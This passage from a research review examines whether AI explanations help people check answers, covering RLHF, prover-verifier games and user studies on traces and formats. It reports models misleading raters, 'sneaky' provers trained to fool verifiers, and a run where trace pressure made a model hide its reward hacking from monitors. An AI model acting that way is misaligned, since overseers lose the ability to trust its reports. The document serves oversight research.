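The remaining evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. Training produced models whose wrong answers fooled more people, and the rerun gives no reason to doubt those measurements. This happened when the model usually lacked the information needed to answer and the reward model couldn't check the answer. Similar conditions could arise in practice, for example if raters judge answers about documents they haven't read and the model lacks the relevant facts. But the experiment doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect, and its percentages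 can't be used to estimate the effect in current chatbots.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems. In those cases the feedback came from users, whose approval a model can also win by agreeing with them, whereas standard RLHF relies on ratings from hired annotators.

### When training rewards only the right answer

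When problems have known answers, developers can reward correctness directly instead of using raters. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with a GPT-4-family model and grade-school word problems like the tile problem. A program compared only the final answer, not the reasoning before it, with the known answer.

The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was valid. They reliably judged solutions from before the training, but were slower and less accurate on later ones, especially on problems the model couldn't reliably solve. Length may partly explain this, since they could read a smaller share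 of a long solution in that time.

The reward explains this result because it depends only on the final answer. A solution that miscounts the tiles, makes a second mistake about their area and still arrives at the correct answer of 50 square feet gets the same reward as a sound one. So does a solution that reaches the right answer through steps nobody can follow. Formal proofs are different because software can check every line. Rewarding correct answers removes the incentive to defend wrong ones, but it adds no incentive to write steps that a person can check.

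### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were correct and legible, meaning clear enough for a reader to accept the right ones and catch the wrong ones. They had a large model, the prover, write solutions for a much smaller model, the verifier, which stood in for a human reader. The prover sometimes had to be helpful and sometimes sneaky.

1. The researchers collected correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, and trained the verifier to score the correct ones higher.
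2. They gave the prover a separate set of problems and assigned it one of the two roles at random.
3. They rewarded the helpful prover for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
4. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training material, reset both models and began again.

The reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for its batch. If a prover's solution to the tile problem ends in 100 square feet and the verifier scores it 0.8 above average, the sneaky prover earns 0.8 and the helpful prover loses 0.8. Either prover loses 1 for a solution that scores below average, whether or not it is correct. The researchers also tried a reward that put the prover's role ahead of the verifier's score, but it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers quickly developed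 different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to spot errors.

The sneaky prover is there to make the verifier harder to fool. If the only wrong solutions a verifier saw were honest mistakes, it might learn that neat solutions are usually right. Training on neat but wrong solutions forces it to rely on other signs of correctness, which the helpful prover then has to provide. If the game worked perfectly, the helpful prover would always be right, and the verifier would accept all its solutions and reject every wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this outcome corresponds to an equilibrium of the game, but only for provers that could produce any solution at all, so real models can only approximate it.

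The verifier also has to be the right size. The method worked when training the verifier had taken between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. When it had taken only a ten-thousandth, the method became unstable and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because such a weak verifier couldn't check them. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from one round to the next. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

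Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as legible as before training and much more often correct. This is encouraging because the benefit carried over to people even though the prover had trained only against a small model.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the same rounds. Early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound, with a single flaw such as a sentence mistranslated into an equation. Contractors caught fewer of the errors as training went on, but this result comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed.

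One of their tests bears directly on whether optimizing a proxy favors wrong answers. The researchers trained separate provers to attack the finished verifiers. One attack rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score, and they counted it as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable until the fifth round of training. Verifiers a hundredth of its size resisted attack after the first round, at least for as long as the attacks ran. Unlike the model with the shortened stories, these provers could see the whole problem. But they only had to fool a small model, and a person might have noticed what it missed.

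### The legibility tax and the translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the original accuracy figures at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other model. A company that adopted the method would trade that accuracy for solutions that people can check.

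Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting a model reason in whatever way works and writing the checkable version separately. Kim and Lee built a system along these lines. They train a solver for correctness alone, then freeze it. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier and is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, the translator is given the true answer and has to argue for a different one.

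Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator, and a model with 1.5 billion for the verifier. On 1,024 grade-school problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right. With the translator, it got 56.9% right, so the loss in accuracy had almost disappeared. Their version of the ordinary game reached only 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the translator's advantage, because the prover in the ordinary game had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score.

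They report only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They didn't test whether people found them easier to check, so they measured only one of the two quantities involved in the legibility tax.

The translator also has to write up the solver's mistakes. It kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, so a large share of the translations supported a wrong answer. Kim and Lee's theory relies on the verifier to reject these. In practice, they penalized the translator when a wrong answer scored above average, but they gave a larger fixed penalty to any translation that scored below average. The translator therefore had little reason to make the solver's errors visible.

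Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends in the solver's answer, which is a much weaker requirement than reporting how the solver reached that answer.

### Grading the trace itself

A developer who wants to know how a model reached its answers might grade its reasoning trace and penalize the model when it mentions taking a shortcut. The model might then take fewer shortcuts, or it might keep taking them and stop mentioning them.

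Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), estimates the effect of training on the reasoning trace. It used a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

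In a comparable run where the thoughts were no longer visible, the model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the thoughts caused the drop in mentions, though the comparison covers only two runs.

Anyone monitoring this run by counting mentions would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by about 26%, as the signs of hacking did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to about 46. A reasoning summary wouldn't have helped, because a summarizer that works from the trace can't report a shortcut that isn't in it.

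## How explanations change readers' trust in right and wrong answers

An unfaithful explanation might still help a reader spot a wrong answer, and a faithful one might not. To measure the effect of explanations, researchers give one group of readers answers with explanations and another group the answers alone, then compare how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Explanations that raise acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones have helped readers tell the two apart, while explanations that raise both equally have only made readers more trusting.

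### One set of exam problems, five presentations

Palod and colleagues compared the main kinds of text that chatbots show. They randomly assigned 125 high school graduates to five groups of 25. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, four of them right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the other four came at random from a larger pool. People earned 25 cents for each correct verdict, which gave them a reason to think before accepting an answer.

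One group saw only the answers. Three other groups each also saw one of R1's full reasoning trace, a short summary of it, or a one-sided post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with up to 250 words each on why the answer might be right and why it might be wrong.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
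|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

The gap between readers' acceptance rates for right and wrong answers measures how well they told the two apart. It is zero for readers who guess and for readers who accept every answer.

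In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people a trace with the answer, rather than the answer alone, raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as large with traces as with two-sided explanations, which the researchers single out as the only presentation that really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, are "persuasive but not informative" because they make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations somewhat better, since they raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though they raised acceptance of right answers more.

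The paper also reports that traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, but in its figures, false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. A footnote attributes this to their limited knowledge, which left them unable to tell right from wrong from the answer alone. That is plausible, but it implies that what the other groups read helped them somewhat.

The study is too small to show whether the two-sided explanation's 7.3-point advantage on wrong answers is more than chance. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers. If readers accept about half of them, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 points, for each group and about 7 points for the difference between two groups. The advantage is therefore about one standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly three times in ten.

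The trace's effect on right answers is a little over two standard errors. But the test of whether traces are informative is the change in the gap, which was 14.8 points with a standard error of about 10. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because each person judged four wrong answers, and a credulous person may accept all four. The study is therefore inconclusive about whether traces inform readers. People in all five groups accepted about half of the wrong answers, whatever they had read.

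### Who benefits from a trace

Before seeing each answer, the participants said whether they could solve the problem. When they said they knew the answer immediately, their verdicts were correct 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, their verdicts were correct 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. The sample was small and these subsets are smaller still, but the pattern makes sense. Someone who can work out the answer has little to gain from reading several pages of text, and may abandon a correct judgment after reading them.

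This may help explain why a larger study got a less favorable result for traces. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test. Some saw only the model's answer, some saw a full trace before it, and some saw a summary beside it. People who saw summaries trusted the system more and enjoyed using it more, but performed no better than people who saw only the answer. With a downloadable model that wrote long traces, people who saw the full trace performed worse. Such problems require logic more than specialist knowledge, so many participants could presumably reason about them unaided, whereas Palod and colleagues had deliberately chosen people who mostly couldn't solve the problems they were given.

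The two studies agree more closely about summaries, which are what most chatbot users see. In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown a summary accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones than people shown only the answer, but both differences could have been due to chance.

People's sense of having understood the model was also a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. After each verdict, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how it reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of R1's own traces. They accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they found a trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they didn't, but their verdicts were correct less often (55.8% compared with 66.7%). Because the question came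 after the verdict, some people may have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

### What changes when the model is usually right

Suppose readers still accept 75% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, as the trace group did, while the model's accuracy rises from 50% to 95%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 95% of the time |
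|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 375 | about 712 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 270 | 27 |
| False trust | 42% | under 4% |
| Misjudgment rate | 54% | 54% |

As in the earlier example of a reader who accepts 60% of wrong answers, false trust falls sharply while the misjudgment rate stays the same. A company could truthfully report that fewer than 4% of the answers its users accept are wrong, even though a user who sees a wrong answer would be just as likely to accept it as before.

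Real acceptance rates would probably not stay the same, because people who find that a model is usually right tend to rely on it more. That can be reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) criticizes the common practice of counting every accepted wrong answer as over-reliance. Suppose a person gets 60% of decisions right and an AI gets 99.999% right. Deferring to the AI is sensible, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether a person defers to whichever party is more likely to be right, given what the person knows at the time.

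By this standard, a reader who accepts every answer from a model that is right 95% of the time may be acting sensibly, and will accept 50 wrong answers per 1,000. An explanation improves on that policy only if it helps the reader find some of those 50 without rejecting too many of the 950 right answers. Readers with the trace group's rates would do much worse, rejecting about 238 right answers to catch 23 wrong ones.

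### Arguments for and against

Two-sided explanations are meant to keep readers from accepting an answer just because they have seen only the case for it. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested them on 80 people using GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them false, from a collection that people had written to fool others. One group of 16 saw only the claims. The other four groups, also of 16, were given additional material for each claim, which was either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, ChatGPT's verdict with a one-sided explanation, both of these, or ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim. ChatGPT's one-sided verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

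| What readers saw | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was right | Correct verdicts when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |

Readers did worse with a wrong one-sided explanation than with no help. The two-sided version prevented this, but it helped readers less when ChatGPT was right. Which version is better depends on p, the share of cases in which the model is right. The share of correct verdicts is 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) with the one-sided version and 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p) with the two-sided version. The two are equal at p = 0.6. If the model is right more often than that, as ChatGPT was here, readers do better with the one-sided version.

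The same calculation on Palod and colleagues' figures puts the break-even point between one-sided and two-sided explanations at about 64%. The two studies were small and used different tasks and models, so the close agreement may be partly luck. If a model is right 95% of the time, Palod and colleagues' rates imply that for every 1,000 answers, two-sided explanations would lead readers to accept about 6 fewer wrong answers and reject about 60 more right ones. That could be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, as with a drug dose, but not for trivia.

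A model can also argue well for a false claim. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT repeated that ranking when arguing for the claim, and correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against it. Both arguments were fluent, and a reader who didn't know the ranking had no way to choose between them. In 41.8% of the written reasons that Si and colleagues analyzed, participants said they had gone with the side that seemed stronger. In another 26.9%, both sides had reached the same conclusion, even though ChatGPT had been told to argue for opposite ones.

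A weak argument against an answer can be a useful clue. Palod and colleagues give the example of a correct answer about an integral. The argument against it lists mistakes someone might make, such as a sign error, but doesn't identify any in the actual answer. A careful reader could take this as mild evidence that the answer was right.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help where explanations don't. In August 2024, 308 people each answered eight difficult yes-or-no or two-choice questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta. Its text came from ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and its links from the search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time, and its responses varied in whether they had an explanation, three links, or both. The researchers counted Theta's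 answer as accepted if the participant submitted the same one.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones because the researchers had picked surprising facts that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds of answer. The rise was smaller for wrong answers, but there was less room for one because people already accepted more than three quarters of them without explanations.

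Sources alone led readers to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither sources nor an explanation. The links in this study were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links might only make an answer look more trustworthy.

Contradictions within an explanation also helped people reject wrong answers. ChatGPT's explanation contradicted itself for three of the twelve wrong answers. One response said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, and then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Although each explanation was a single short paragraph, people still accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three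 questions had contradictions, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

Si and colleagues likewise found that people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation most often cited self-contradiction (40.7% of cases). Training might remove this clue. After Wen and colleagues trained their reading model with human feedback, its arguments became more consistent, and people accepted more of its wrong answers.

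### Length and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied features of explanations that are unrelated to their quality. They asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and covered academic subjects and trivia.

The researchers measured discrimination as the chance that a person rates a random right answer as more likely to be correct than a random wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. People who read ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same questions. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

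In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. The longest explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest were bare statements of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. The phrase "persuasive but not informative" fits these extra words better than it fits Palod and colleagues' traces.

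The wording also had a strong effect, which could be useful. When the researchers kept only the judgments where the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Though they could recognize a doubtful answer, they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one.

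A matching tone helps only if the model's confidence is justified. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a sentence of certainty or doubt to the end of a model's reasoning. Each of 68 participants saw six answers to factual questions, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. Participants accepted 96% of answers with a confident closing sentence, 91% with none and 84% with a hesitant one. The gap between sound and flawed reasoning was smaller, with 94% and 86% of answers accepted. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or at the click of a button made no significant difference.

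An answer can be right even when the reasoning is flawed, so the 86% is not a misjudgment rate. In Sun and colleagues' example, the model correctly says that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but its reasoning first places Miami in California and then notes that it lies on the Atlantic. Rejecting that answer because of the flawed reasoning would be a mistake. Several participants said that such mismatches made them wary.

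*Critical or Compliant?*, a 2025 study of people judging an AI's moral reasoning, found that a confident tone made participants scrutinize the reasoning less but didn't change how much they said they trusted it. Asking users whether they trust a chatbot could therefore miss this effect.

### Why explanations persuade

One proposed cause is fluency. People tend to take easy reading as a sign that a text is true or that they have understood it. Kim and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people find explanations compelling even when they contain little information, and that superficial features matter most to people with little time or knowledge. The results on length fit this account, as do those of Fernandes and colleagues, whose participants substantially overestimated their own performance in every condition. Statistically, the pleasantness of the interaction explained the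 link between the presentation and these overestimates, while trust did not. The researchers regard this as consistent with fluency, though they didn't vary fluency directly.

Palod and colleagues speculate that traces also persuade readers because they resemble an expert's work. R1's trace for the integral includes a known trick, a question about whether it really applies, and the warning "we must be cautious", all before the final answer. A reader may infer that the writer was careful. Readers accepted such long, repetitive text about as often as a polished explanation, which fluency alone wouldn't predict. No one in these studies tested Palod and colleagues' idea by removing the expert-sounding phrases from a trace.

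People may also mistake a good justification for an account of how the model works. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine treated its responses as at least a partial explanation of how it had reached its answers, some because the responses went step by step or cited sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly rejected this idea.

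Finally, readers may see no reason to look for flaws in an argument whose conclusion they already believe. *Critical or Compliant?* reports that people often overlooked flawed reasoning when they agreed with the outcome, and that missing steps were the hardest flaw to notice. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users. A user who hints at an answer may therefore get an explanation that supports it, and then examine that explanation less closely because it matches what they thought.

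### The cost of checking

Even a reader who knows all this may decide not to check, because checking takes time. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, a check would catch an error with probability d, and accepting a wrong answer costs L. Leaving aside checks that wrongly reject a right answer, a check that costs c is worth making when

(1 − p) × d × L > c.

If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, the expected benefit of checking an answer falls by 90%, and many checks are no longer worthwhile. An explanation can make checking easier or more likely to catch an error by giving the reader something specific to check. But if it only sounds good, the reader becomes more confident in the answer and checks less.

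Behavior in these studies is consistent with the idea that checking takes time and effort. Of Kim and colleagues' 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. People who clicked spent about two minutes on a question, compared with one minute for those who didn't. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. The people who chose to click may have been more careful already, and even so they were wrong most of the time. In Si and colleagues' study, people took 2.5 minutes per claim with the Wikipedia paragraphs and 1.0 minute with the explanation. Their overall accuracy was about the same, but they made different errors.

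Outside the laboratory, 66% of employees in a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a 2025 qualitative study of 192 people, cites this survey.

Making people more wary doesn't necessarily change what they do. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for asking questions about scientific papers, which shows the evidence for each claim in an answer. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used this interface, but relied on its answers about as much as before. Warnings can even replace checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw one type of uncertainty label, which marked the relations within an answer, did fewer internet searches and opened fewer links, relying instead on the model and its labels.

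The formats people prefer can have a similar drawback. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. People preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but with those formats their trust was high and their willingness to verify was low. Those formats also led people to flag correct reasoning as wrong more often.

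### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the reader verify the answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a way through, and a person has to decide whether to believe it. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze, which may take a long search. If the AI draws the path, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

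Claude correctly gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and a reader can quickly check this the same way. Since 1071 is 21 × 51 and 462 is 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor greater than 1, 21 must be the greatest common divisor. This check works whether or not Claude found the number that way. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important that an explanation be verifiable than faithful.

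Most explanations don't give readers a way to check the answer. When an AI predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and lists the factors that influenced it most, the list may describe the model accurately, but a judge can't use it to confirm the prediction. The same format can work for one question and fail for another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but can't confirm that a film review is positive from highlighted praise, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

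Fok and Weld reviewed 29 earlier experimental tasks, looking for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of these, including maze solving and trivia, and in all five the pair did better. In 21 others, explanations did not allow verification and the pair did not do better. In the remaining three, the pair did better with or without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as verifiable, and most of the unsuccessful ones were lists of influential factors or highlighted words, so the review also compares different kinds of explanation and task.

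Explanations can be useful without meeting that demanding standard. In Si and colleagues' study, readers were right 59% of the time when they saw only the claim and 74% of the time when they also saw an explanation. ChatGPT alone was right 78% of the time, so readers would have done slightly better by copying its verdicts. Such gains help people who would otherwise be guessing, but they can come simply from following a model that is more accurate than they are.

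A verifiable explanation also has to cover the question asked. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the AI must say which one is nearest. If it draws the path to the exit it chose, the reader can confirm that the path is valid but not that the exit is the nearest. For that, the reader would need the shortest paths to all three exits. A multiple-choice answer has the same problem when its explanation soundly supports option A but doesn't address B, C and D.

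## How readers find the wrong step in a multi-step answer

Even when an explanation contains everything needed to check an answer, the reader still has to find the wrong step. Several kinds of check can help, and each catches some errors that the others miss.

### Four ways to check the tile solution

The bad tile solution contains four claims: the floor has 200 tiles, each tile is half a foot long, each tile covers 0.5 square feet, and the floor covers 100 square feet.

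A reader can start by working out which earlier claims each claim depends on. The total depends on the number of tiles and the area of one tile, and the area of one tile depends on the length of its side. This check would catch a number with no source, or a step that used a different value from the one found earlier, but it doesn't expose the error here because every number comes from the right place.

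The reader can find the error by taking the earlier claims as given at each step and checking whether the next one follows. Ten times 20 is 200, six inches is half a foot, and 200 times 0.5 is 100, so those steps pass. The step from a side of half a foot to an area of 0.5 square feet fails, because 0.5 times 0.5 is 0.25.

A multiplication late in a solution can be done correctly and still give a wrong result because it uses a wrong value from an earlier step. People can reasonably disagree about whether to call such a step wrong. For this reason, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written math solutions in which experts marked the errors, defines the task as finding the earliest wrong step.

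The reader can also check whether anything is missing. Every number in the problem appears in the solution, but no calculation turns the tile's length into an area. Missing steps are hard to find because nothing on the page marks them, and they were the hardest flaw to notice in the study of moral reasoning described earlier.

Finally, the reader can compare the answer with an independent estimate. The floor measures 5 feet by 10, so its area should be about 50 square feet, half the model's answer. This check is quick and doesn't require reading the steps. It shows that the solution contains an error but not where, so someone who wants to correct the solution or learn from it still has to test the steps.

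### Nine kinds of error

Zhou and colleagues used a set of GSM8K solutions in which earlier researchers had planted nine types of error. The table illustrates each type using the tile problem. These examples didn't appear in the study.

| Error type | Example | Resulting answer | Check that finds the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Divides 60 inches by 12 and gets 6 feet | 60 | Test the step |
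| Counting | Adds up only nine of the ten tiles in a row | 45 | Test the step |
| Context value | Uses 8-inch tiles | 89 | Trace the value to the problem |
| Contradictory step | Finds a width of 5 feet, then uses 4 | 40 | Follow the dependencies |
| Missing step | Multiplies 60 by 120 and never converts to feet | 7,200 | Look for what is missing |
| Hallucination | Subtracts 15 square feet for a bathtub that isn't in the problem | 35 | Trace the value to the problem |
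| Unit conversion | Gives a half-foot tile an area of 0.5 square feet | 100 | Test the step |
| Operator | Adds 5 and 10 instead of multiplying | 15 | Test the step |
| Formula confusion | Uses the formula for a perimeter | 30 | Test the step |

A second exact calculation would reveal all nine errors, since none of them leads to 50. A rough estimate is less dependable, because someone who expects an answer around 50 might accept 45 or 60.

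### Plain text against interactive formats

Zhou and colleagues tested 125 undergraduates at two US universities. Each judged ten solutions of four to seven steps. One solution was correct, and the other nine each contained a different type of error. Participants who marked a solution as incorrect also had to name the wrong step. They had no time limit.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four formats: plain text, text split into steps that readers paged through with buttons, lines of simplified program code, or a graph. In Zhou and colleagues' graph of the correct tile solution, arrows marked "÷12" lead from 60 inches to 5 feet and from 120 inches to 10 feet, and arrows marked "×" lead from those two lengths to 50 square feet. In a graph of the bad solution, an arrow would have to run from a length to an area with no multiplication marked on it.

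| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

People did better with all three interactive formats than with plain text. They were also slightly faster, though the differences in time between pairs of formats weren't statistically significant.

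The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A participant who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any format. The researchers acknowledge the imbalance and say a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions, which they thought would tire participants.

Some of what the figures leave open can be worked out. If people caught a share s of the wrong solutions and accepted a share r of the correct ones, then

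accuracy = 0.9s + 0.1r.

Since r must lie between 0 and 1, the plain-text group caught between 71% and 82% of the wrong solutions, and the graph group caught between 84% and 95%. The graph group therefore caught more errors whatever the value of r. But its members might also have been more likely to reject correct solutions. Each person saw only one correct solution, so the study provides little evidence about false alarms.

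The localization results are more convincing, because a reader who marks every answer as incorrect still has to find the wrong step among four to seven. The localization gain was also larger, at 19 points for the graph.

The paper's statistics appear to contain mistakes. The paper reports the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time, using a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by ranking their scores. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to all give that value, so at least two of the three are probably copying errors. The follow-up tests, which compare formats in pairs, do have different values for accuracy and localization, and in them each interactive format did better than plain text. However, one is reported as U = 300.8, which is impossible because U can only be a whole number or end in .5.

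The study also doesn't show which feature helped. All three interactive formats kept the problem and a short summary of its values beside the solution and gave each quantity its own color, which makes it easier to trace a value back to the problem. Accuracy didn't differ significantly among the three formats, so most of the benefit may have come from these shared features.

The study does not show that any format helps readers find a particular type of error. In the appendix, the differences between formats are not significant for any of the nine types, although the interactive formats tended to score higher on most. Only about 31 people used each format, and each person judged one solution of each type. If about 80% answered correctly, the standard error for each format's score on a given type would be around 7 percentage points, so even fairly large differences could be due to chance.

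### The formats people prefer

Lim and colleagues compared six ways of writing out a solution. They had GPT-5 solve each problem, in arithmetic, factual research or logic, six times, with different instructions for each format. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, and planted a single error in some of the solutions.

The formats included a direct answer and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. In a third format, GPT-5 made several attempts and took a majority vote. In the plan-then-solve format, it first wrote a plan, such as finding the area of one tile and multiplying by the number of tiles, and then carried it out. Another format split the problem into smaller questions, and the last adapted a general template for problems of that kind.

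Fifty people said whether each solution contained an error and, if so, in which step. At the end, they voted for the format they found most helpful.

| Format | Votes | Wrong step identified | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Step by step | 11 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Several attempts | 0 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
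| Plan, then solve | 13 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Smaller questions | 11 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Template | 7 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

Plan-then-solve received the most votes, but people who used it often picked the wrong step. Its localization rate was 38 points lower than that of plain step-by-step reasoning, a gap of more than three standard errors. The difference in false alarms is much less certain because it is based on five mistakes against two. The preference for plan-then-solve is also weak, since it won by two votes and five people saw no difference between the formats.

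The localization figures cover only people who named a step. Among everyone shown a planted error, 21 of 24 located it with step-by-step reasoning and 12 of 24 with plan-then-solve, a gap of about the same size.

People were also poor judges of which format helped them find errors. The format with smaller questions got the most votes both for making it easy to see where the reasoning went wrong and for helping people evaluate a solution critically. It had the second-highest localization rate, but also the highest rate of false alarms. In a real task, a false alarm wastes the reader's time and may lead them to replace a correct step with a wrong one.

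A plan might make an error harder to locate because each step then appears twice, once in the plan and once in the solution. If the plan says to multiply the number of tiles by half a square foot, and the solution then does so, a reader could reasonably blame either line. Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They note that the formats also differed in length and wording because each came from different instructions, and that these differences may explain some of the results.

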